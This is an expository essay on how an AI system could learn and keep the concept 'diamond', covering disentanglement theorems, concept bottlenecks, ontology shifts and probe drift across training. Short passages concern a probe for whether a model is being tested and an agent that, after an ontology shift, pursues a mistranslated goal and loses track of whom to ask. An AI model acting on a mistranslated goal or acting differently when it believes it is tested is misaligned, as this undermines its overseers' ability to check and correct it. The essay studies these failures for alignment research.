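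Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, using six methods. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and how strongly it pushed for separation together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in real data that might favour the right factors. Even so, the methods of the time evidently didn't exploit such structure reliably.

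### Pairs of scenes

A pair of pictures can rule out the mixed variables $u_1$ and $u_2$. Suppose someone photographs a stone, then replaces it with a harder one of the same colour and takes a second picture. Hardness goes from 0 to 1 and colour stays at 0, but $u_1$ goes from 0 to 0.71 and $u_2$ from 0 to −0.71. Given that only one factor changed, the learner has to reject the description that uses $u_1$ and $u_2$, because both of them changed.

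Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. In each pair, $k$ of the $d$ factors may change, and the learner knows $k$ but not which ones. Given unlimited pairs, every model that fits them has one variable for each true factor, in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that the picture determines all of them. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged within both of two randomly chosen pairs. With ten factors, this is possible only if at least five change at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover the simplest case, in which only one factor changes.

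In practice the method worked better when fewer factors changed. The algorithm doesn't need $k$ as an input. It compares its descriptions of the two pictures, treats the variables that differ least as shared, and averages them so that they match. On five collections of pictures, including photographs of a real robot arm, it consistently separated the factors better than methods that used single pictures. Models with better separation also tended to support classifiers that coped with a changed setting, such as training only on red objects and testing on other colours. This is encouraging because a classifier meant to detect diamonds might learn to detect jewellers' shops instead, but the researchers made the pairs from collections whose factors they already knew.

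For diamond, the difficult condition to meet is that the picture must determine the factors, because a moissanite can look just like a diamond. The films would also have to show a test that separates them. Diamond will scratch moissanite, but not the other way round. Diamond will also burn away when heated enough in oxygen, while moissanite and cubic zirconia won't. A useful pair of films would change only the material and keep the furnace, lighting and cut of stone the same.

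Even these films would not fully satisfy the theorem. Composition is categorical rather than continuous, and it affects both hardness and density, so the two are not independent.

Scratch tests add information about which of two stones is harder. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) analyses rankings like these, matched pairs, and labels for some of the factors, and identifies when each kind of weak supervision guarantees that a model learns the factors separately.

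### Interventions

Causal representation learning allows the factors to influence one another, as composition influences hardness. It often relies on interventions, in which an experimenter deliberately changes one factor. A perfect intervention sets the factor to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proved that perfect interventions can identify the factors up to their order and scale. With imperfect interventions, each learned variable may still mix a few factors.

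Suppose jewellers usually put diamonds in gold rings and moissanites in silver ones. Putting moissanite in every ring would be a perfect intervention on the material. Putting it only in the cheaper gold rings would be imperfect, because the ring would still influence which stone it got. Heating a stone is an intervention on its temperature, so it can reveal the stone's material but doesn't change it.

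The learner may not need to know which factor the experimenter changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that this knowledge is unnecessary when there are two factors and the learner has ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each.

### Collections selected by a concept

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, set a more modest goal, which is to recover only the concepts that someone cares about. They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space, so that $a\cdot z$ measures how much of the concept a scene has. The learner gets one unfiltered collection of scenes and several filtered ones. To make a filtered collection, someone keeps the scenes in which the concept seems to have a target value $b$. Her estimates contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, so the collection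 has the distribution

$$p_b(z)\;\propto\;p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a\cdot z-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

We can see why this helps by returning to hardness, so that $a\cdot z=z_1$, and filtering for two target values, $b$ and $b'$. Comparing the two collections gives

$$\log\frac{p_b(z)}{p_{b'}(z)}=\frac{b-b'}{\sigma^2}\,z_1+\text{constant}$$

The left side is a ratio that a network can estimate by learning to tell which collection a picture came from. This ratio is a property of the pictures, so it stays the same whatever variables the network uses to describe them. All models of this kind that fit both collections must therefore assign the same values for hardness, apart from their scale and zero point.

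The theorem extends this to $n$ concepts and requires at least $n+2$ collections, including the unfiltered one, regardless of the size of the hidden space. In Rajendran and colleagues' example, seven collections are enough to recover five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, while methods that recover every factor need about 1,000. The theorem also requires that different points in the space produce different pictures and that, for any two concepts, some collection selects for the first but not the second. To recover hardness, density and clarity, five collections would be enough: one unfiltered, one filtered for each property alone, and one filtered for all three at different target values.

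In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. The researchers also used the framework to steer LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, toward truthful answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent. An existing technique reached 28.8 per cent and disturbed the model's other predictions less. The researchers assumed that the model already represented truth as a direction, so this experiment doesn't test the theorem.

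Filtering errors are the main obstacle for diamond, because the theorem requires them to be independent of everything else in the scene. Someone who picks out diamonds by eye will reject glass and keep moissanite, so her errors depend on what the stone is. She is filtering for "looks like diamond", and if the other conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the learner will recover that concept instead of diamond. Wentworth expected this mistake from a trainer who rewards a robot for approaching fakes. A developer would do better to filter with an instrument that measures density or hardness.

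### A test on real equipment

Most tests of these methods use simulated data because, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes, the true factors in real data are difficult to label. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by using a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. They knew the true factors because they set all five themselves: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of two rotating polarising filters. A network trained with labels could read the five settings from the images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

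The first of the three methods tested, from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), learns to distinguish ordinary images from those in which an experimenter has shifted one factor. With 60,000 simulated images, its variables had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true factors. With the same number of real images, the average was 0.285. The real images contained camera noise and small fluctuations in the light that the simulator left out, and the method apparently couldn't handle them.

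The second method compares several instruments' readings of the same scene. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one sensor measured each angle almost exactly. The third learns from sequences of interventions and failed on both real and simulated data. Gamella and colleagues couldn't fully explain these failures, which may come from the design of the networks or from too little data.

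They didn't test Rajendran's algorithm, which uses a similar contrastive approach. But the tunnel has only five factors, and they relate to the images in a simple way. A method that can't separate those factors is unlikely to separate a stone's composition from everything else in a workshop. Even a good score can be hard to interpret, since *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every standard measure of success fails in at least one common kind of evaluation.

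### Training on what people find similar

People can also show a network directly how they group things. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. They used a large set of human judgments in which each person saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. If $s_{ab}$ is the similarity between pictures $a$ and $b$ in a network's representation, the usual model of this choice is

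$$P(c\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}}+e^{s_{ac}}+e^{s_{bc}}}$$

The researchers first adjusted one vision model until it predicted people's choices. They then used this "teacher" to label many more triplets of ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned other vision models to match its labels. They aimed to capture several levels of similarity at once, so that two breeds of dog are close together and both are closer to a cat than to a lorry.

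The fine-tuned models agreed better with people on new judgments. They were also better at learning categories from a few examples and at handling pictures unlike those in training. These were large, widely used models, so the method has been shown to work at a scale where the identifiability methods have not.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between how much a model agreed with people and how well it learned from few examples. Models with very high or very low agreement did well, while those in between did worst.

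A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a teacher asks which of two pictures is more like a third, and the model's answer matches the human one a fraction $q$ of the time. Correcting each answer takes an average of 1 bit of information when $q$ is 0.5, but only 0.47 bits when $q$ is 0.9 or 0.1, by the same formula as the two gemmologists' redundancy error. A model that is nearly always wrong in the same way is easy to correct, so agreement with people helps but isn't necessary. We can't tell from the comparison whether agreement caused the better learning, because the 491 models also differed in many other ways. Muttenthaler's experiment is better evidence of causation because it changed the agreement by further training.

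Similarity judgments would help a network learn the concept of diamond only if people judged similarity by material. Nearly everyone who saw pictures of a diamond ring, a moissanite ring and a saw blade with diamond grit would pick the saw blade as the odd one out. Training on that answer would move the network's representations of the two rings closer together and those of the two diamond objects further apart. Developers could instead give gemmologists laboratory reports and ask them to judge by material, but a network given only the pictures would have no way to reproduce their answers.

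### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its decisions in two steps. One part of the network looks at the picture $x$ and gives a score for each of a list of named concepts, and a second part sees only those scores. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. If $g$ is the first part, $f$ the second, $y$ the right answer and $c_j$ the correct label for concept $j$, training can minimise

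$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels matter. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and a person could correct a wrong concept score and so change the final answer. A model for diamonds might use "clear", "facet edges look double" and "sank in the liquid". If it accepted a moissanite, someone could see which of these scores was wrong.

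The weakness is that a score can carry more than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "clear" is 0.90 for a clear stone in a shop and 0.96 for a clear stone anywhere else. Both look like a confident "yes". But if the second part of the network computes

$$100\,(0.93-\text{score})$$

it gets 3 in the shop and −3 elsewhere. The decision now depends on the shop, although no concept on the list mentions one.

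Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their network classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". For any other digit, the correct labels are both "no", which doesn't indicate whether the digit is odd or even, yet the network did much better than chance.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would block the leak in the diamond example, since 0.90 and 0.96 both become 1. But rounding also discards information about uncertainty, and accuracy will suffer if the list of concepts is incomplete. A bottleneck also doesn't ensure that the network learns the named concepts correctly. If the labels for "has the diamond lattice" come from people looking at photographs, the network may learn "looks like diamond" instead in the first step, and the second step will use that concept.

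*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) combines named concepts with identifiability. It first learns causal variables, then uses labels to find which variable matches each concept and how to convert between them. Since this leaves much less to learn from labels, a small number of carefully tested stones might be enough. But it assumes that the first stage has separated the right variables, and that stage failed in the light tunnel.

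### The same output from a different network

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training can produce a disorganised representation even when the output is perfect. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and giving its brightness. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site made mutated copies of the networks that drew them. The researchers then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

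The final pictures were nearly identical, but the networks worked differently. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent.

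If a robot's concept of diamond were fractured, the robot might have separate representations for rings, drill bits and rough stones. Each could work well on familiar examples. Rewarding the robot for approaching rings might then attach a goal to only one of these representations, and a developer who found it with a probe could easily mistake it for the whole concept.

It is still a hypothesis that large networks are like this. The experiment used a handful of pictures and tiny networks, each trained on a single picture, so nothing rewarded them for storing a regularity once and reusing it. A language model has to use the same facts in millions of texts, which may encourage better organisation. The evolved networks also had an unusual history, because no one was trying to produce a skull from the start. The experiment does show that networks with very different representations can produce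 perfect output, so developers have to look inside a network or test it on changed cases to find out which kind it has.

### What a feed-forward network can represent

A network's architecture could limit which concepts it can learn, however it is trained. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, argue that standard feed-forward networks, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers with no loops, "cannot capture but trivial concepts".

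Their example is the concept of an even number. A network takes a number as input and answers "even" if its output is at least 0.5. Along the number line, a network built from the usual operations can switch between "even" and "odd" only a finite number of times, so beyond some point it must give the same answer for every number. A network with a loop can solve the problem by repeatedly subtracting 1 and flipping a switch until it reaches zero. The result also depends on which operations the network uses, because a unit that computes $\cos(\pi n)$ gives 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one.

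A concept is "trivial" in the technical sense used here if the inputs it covers form a finite number of simple pieces, each of which could shrink to a point without tearing. The number of pieces has no upper limit, so a trivial concept can be extremely complicated. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that a large enough network can approximate a concept as closely as we like within a bounded range of inputs. Photographs have a fixed number of pixels with a limited range of brightness, so the theorem gives little reason to think that a feed-forward network can't recognise diamonds in them. It applies even less to a language model that feeds its own output back in as it writes, which Achille and Soatto count as a form of recursion.

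Achille and Soatto's argument about active observers matters more for diamond. A system that only watches recordings can always be fooled by a forger who has matched everything recorded so far, but one that chooses its own tests can keep checking for evidence the forger hasn't prepared. They conclude that such a system can settle on the right identity in a finite time, although no one outside it can be sure when this has happened, so people have to keep checking. A forger who generates fake videos could adapt to each new test, but a moissanite's composition is fixed, so one good test of it will distinguish the stone from diamond.

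### Guarantees, assumptions and scale

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled single pictures | No particular set of factors | Helpful structure in the data | Simple pictures, over 12,000 models |
| Pairs of scenes | One variable per factor, up to order and scale | Independent, continuous factors that the picture determines | Five picture collections, one of a real robot arm |
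| Interventions | The same | Perfect interventions, and often a noise-free camera | Simulations, and a light tunnel where the methods failed |
| Collections selected by a concept | The chosen concepts, up to scale and shift | A concept that is a direction, and errors unrelated to the scene | Artificial data with two to four concepts |
| Human similarity judgments | Nothing proven | People judge the relevant kind of similarity | Large vision models |
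| Concept bottlenecks | The decision uses only the concept scores | Correct labels and no leakage | X-rays and photographs of birds |

The methods with proofs have worked mainly on small or artificial problems, and the one that improved large models has no proof. None of the experiments tried to separate two materials that look alike. A version of the light tunnel could do this at modest cost, with a tray of stones of known composition, a furnace, a scratching tool and a camera. The experimenter would swap the stones at random, so their material would not depend on the lighting, the cut or the setting. She could train one network on pairs of films from the camera and another on the same films in random order, then compare how well each separated diamond from a lookalike that neither network had seen.

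## When the system's picture of the world changes

A network may learn the right concept of diamond and lose it later, because a capable system keeps learning after it has acquired its goal. Further learning can cause an ontology shift, which is a change in the terms the system uses to describe the world, such as from atoms to nuclei and electrons. If the goal uses the old terms, the system has to translate it before it can use the new model to judge plans.

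### Carbon before anyone knew about nuclei

The Arbital article on ontology identification illustrates this with programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their agent's world model, each atom is a token with a number for its element, which is 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. This works well as long as the agent's model represents matter as atoms.

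The agent then does experiments that reveal nuclei and electrons. Its new model contains no 6s, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. Suppose it still gives a small probability $p$ to worlds in which atoms are basic objects. If $D$ is the amount of diamond by the old count, the expected score of an action $a$ is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{atoms are basic},\, a]$$

Only the second term depends on the action, so the agent chooses as if atoms were certainly basic, even if $p$ is one in a billion. It would give up a warehouse full of real diamonds for a slightly better result in a world it considers almost impossible.

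The agent in the article is a version of AIXI that can consider only worlds made of basic atoms. The simplest such world that explains the results of quantum experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends its output to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside this computer, and its actions are hard to predict.

A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been six-proton nuclei surrounded by electrons, and would still want the same stones. On Arbital, "utility rebinding" means redefining a goal's terms so that the goal applies to a new model. Putnam would say that "carbon" already referred to these atoms before anyone knew about protons, but his theory doesn't give an agent a procedure to run.

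### Whether carbon-14 counts

Rebinding can also raise questions that didn't arise under the old goal, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and radioactive. Half the atoms in such a diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

An agent that has just discovered neutrons may still not know whether to treat carbon-14 as carbon when pursuing its goal. A jeweller would reject a radioactive diamond, but an engineer who wanted to power a small battery with its radiation would need one. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but he could specify that in advance only because he already knew neutrons existed.

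Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe minds by their parts, we have to decide how much to care about a mind that has only some of them. A formula that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that moral question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

srconstantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, points out a circularity here. How good a concept is depends on the goal, and people state their goals in the terms of some ontology. Her answer is to build each new ontology from the previous one, which seems right but makes the result depend on where one starts.

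*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) separates changes in how finely a model describes the same surroundings from changes of context. Replacing atoms with nuclei and electrons is a change of the first kind, and a fairly easy one, because each old term corresponds to a combination of new ones. A change is difficult when the new theory has nothing corresponding to the old term.

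### Mapping the old model onto the new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) proposed a way to automate the translation for small models. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. A table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

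The method looks for a table $\phi$ that converts each new state into probabilities over old states, and a table $\phi^{-1}$ that converts in the other direction. The two need not be exact inverses. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, for instance, we could translate the current state into the old model, work out the effect there and translate back. De Blanc therefore minimises the total mismatch:

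$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

$D$ measures how much two tables of probabilities differ, by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their columns. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the tables in his printed formula have the wrong sizes to multiply.)

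His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program ran ten times from random starting points, and its best result for $\phi$ was:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
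|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new location's value is the average value of the old locations it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. Only the fifth location gets a value of 1, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the old third location, the new fourth location would be worth 1 and the new middle one about 0.5. That is a reasonable compromise, but nothing about the corridor makes it the correct one.

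The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also quickly becomes impractical as models grow, because a model with only 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states and $\phi$ needs a column for each. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find something better.

Another weakness, which matters for diamond, is that the method ignores the names of the states and uses only how they behave. Suppose the old model has separate states for diamond and moissanite, but the two produce the same sensor readings and respond the same way to every action the agent can take. Swapping them leaves the mismatch unchanged, so the translated goal could favour moissanite.

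### Finding diamond again

Programmers could describe diamond and have the agent search each new model for whatever fits the description, instead of translating the whole model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes this approach, defining a goal by specifications that will match objects in the model an agent learns. Arbital sketches a search for things that are made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons and are bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern.

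A description of diamond works only if programmers can guess how a future model will represent matter, and a model based on fields might contain no separate "things" to count. The description can also unintentionally determine which carbon isotopes count. Arbital's version requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-13 as well as carbon-14.

One could define the goal as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This requires no guess about the new theory of physics, because the pictures stay the same when the theory changes. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the camera, the photographer and sometimes a moissanite mistaken for a diamond. Christiano added that a very advanced system might conclude that distant superintelligences are simulating many copies of it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever those superintelligences chose.

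Another proposal is to keep "diamond" at its own level of a layered model. A practical system would model an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If its goal refers to diamond as a material, replacing the physics underneath needn't affect the goal. This seems the most natural proposal, since people knew and wanted diamonds long before they knew about carbon. But Arbital reports that nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such layered models, even with unlimited computing power. The levels also have to connect, because an agent that grows diamond from gas has to know which arrangements of particles count as the material. It therefore still needs rebinding when the physics changes.

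The system could also ask its programmers. This is sensible for a question about carbon-14, which anyone can understand after a short explanation. However, the system has to notice that there is a question, and the same change in its picture of the world may also break its definition of "programmer". If it defines programmers as beings made of carbon atoms and then finds only quantum fields, it won't know whom to ask. Arbital suggests defining them as the agents who caused the system's code, because that definition might survive a change of physics better.

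### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the agent that ran past the coin, treats ontology shifts as part of a broader problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. It is meant to deal with "model splintering", in which features or concepts shift as the world changes.

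In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong puts visiting an unfamiliar place and changing ontology on the same continuum. He says there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several. The system that let a person choose between two hypotheses about the coin game's reward is a small example of the second case. A diamond-making system could similarly propose two versions of its goal, one that includes carbon-14 and one that doesn't.

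Developers can practise this approach on ordinary cases, such as diamonds outside shops, before a system discovers any new physics. But it works only if the system proposes the right version and the person understands the choice. Armstrong's online series, also called *Concept Extrapolation*, gives the extreme example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields, where the original concept may hardly make sense. A person might then be unable to say which version she prefers.

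### When only the encoding changes

Physicists have seldom changed their minds about what matter is ultimately made of. Arbital predicts a different kind of shift much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about them. A goal or probe attached to the old representation could then fail. Researchers can already measure this, because networks change their internal representations throughout training.

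During pretraining the changes can be large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fitted features to a small language model, Pythia-70m, after 3,000 steps of training, where they explained 91 per cent of the variation in its activations. At step 143,000 the same features did worse than guessing the average. Rotating the features to match the later model raised the figure to 73 per cent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to the old and new activations for the same inputs, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift.

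Individual neurons are an even less stable place to attach a goal. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) followed a model through 35 saved copies and found that its behaviour settled while the neurons responsible for it kept changing. If developers used Byrnes's plan for setting a concept's value and marked particular neurons, they would have to find the concept's neurons again after further training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks changes between saved copies by learning one shared dictionary of features for them and recording which features appear, persist or vanish.

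Concepts change less once pretraining is over. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned chat version of each model and to a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on the main test the probes' detection scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

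The probes' mistakes also persisted. In a second set of requests, the original probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. On the models trained on reasoning, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent. A probe that had learned "looks like diamond" could persist just as well, so persistence would not be evidence that a probe had learned the right concept.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with a probe for whether a model is being tested. The probe's direction was almost identical across three stages of post-training, with cosines of at least 0.998, where 1 means no change. The cosine between the base model's direction and the post-trained directions was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

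### Carrying a concept to another model

When developers replace a model with a larger one, they need to transfer the concept to the new network. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposed doing this with a linear map from a small model to a larger one in the same family. *VERS* (2026) tested such maps on Qwen3 models. A direction mapped from a 1.7-billion-parameter model made larger models' reasoning shorter and less hesitant at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. Using the small model's tools to describe the larger models' whole internal states worked much less well.

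Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred concepts among three models from different families, using maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred directions for changing behaviour kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. A developer might therefore still detect "diamond" in a new model after losing much of her ability to steer with it.

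The maps can be as simple as a rotation. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between a text-only model and one that also takes images as input. They used it to carry over the difference between "elephant" and "dog", which were not among those words. Adding this difference to the second model's activations made it identify a dog in a photograph as an elephant. But elephants and dogs are easy to tell apart, and Koepke and colleagues found that models' representations match much better on broad categories than on details. The same experiment with diamond and moissanite would be more informative.

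These maps do in practice what de Blanc wanted $\phi$ to do, and they work for networks far too large for his method. But they can't recover a distinction that the new network no longer stores, or settle one that the old network never made, such as whether carbon-14 counts. None of these experiments tested what happens when a system learns that one of its basic categories was wrong.

### Whether reward keeps the old concept in use

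Turner expects rewards to protect the diamond concept as the robot's world model develops, an effect he calls "job security". The concept already guides the robot to diamonds, so each reward strengthens its influence. A new, more alien concept can do little to improve the robot's behavior, so it gains little influence.

The earlier calculation with shops and stones shows how this could work. Each feature's influence grows at a rate proportional to the remaining error. If the diamond concept already contributes a score of 5 to the right answer, the remaining error is $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.007, compared with 0.5 at the start. A new concept of the same strength would gain influence about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start.

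This protection weakens wherever the old concept makes mistakes, because the error there is large again. It would also protect "looks like diamond" if the robot learned that concept instead. The concept itself can also change while the robot keeps relying on it, because Turner's robot continues its self-supervised learning throughout, and that training can change what activates the concept whether or not the change leads to more diamonds. When a commenter said he was nervous that the mechanism might not work, Turner agreed.

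Measurements give Turner's claim some support. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for many concepts through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and all the directions it plotted moved only about 11 to 15 degrees. They included concepts as different as "breakfast" and "police", so a short period of training seems to leave concepts stable in general, rather than specially protecting those that earn reward. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning left a model's activations almost unchanged. A fairer test of Turner's claim would continue self-supervised learning alongside the rewards, and compare how far the diamond concept drifts with and without rewards.

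Turner lists a sudden ontology shift among his open questions. His example is an AI that at first thinks it is a robot and then realises it is a program running on many servers. If it values being near diamonds, it has to work out whether "near" now means near the robot's body, near the servers or nothing. Its earlier rewards don't determine the answer, because they depended only on where the robot was.
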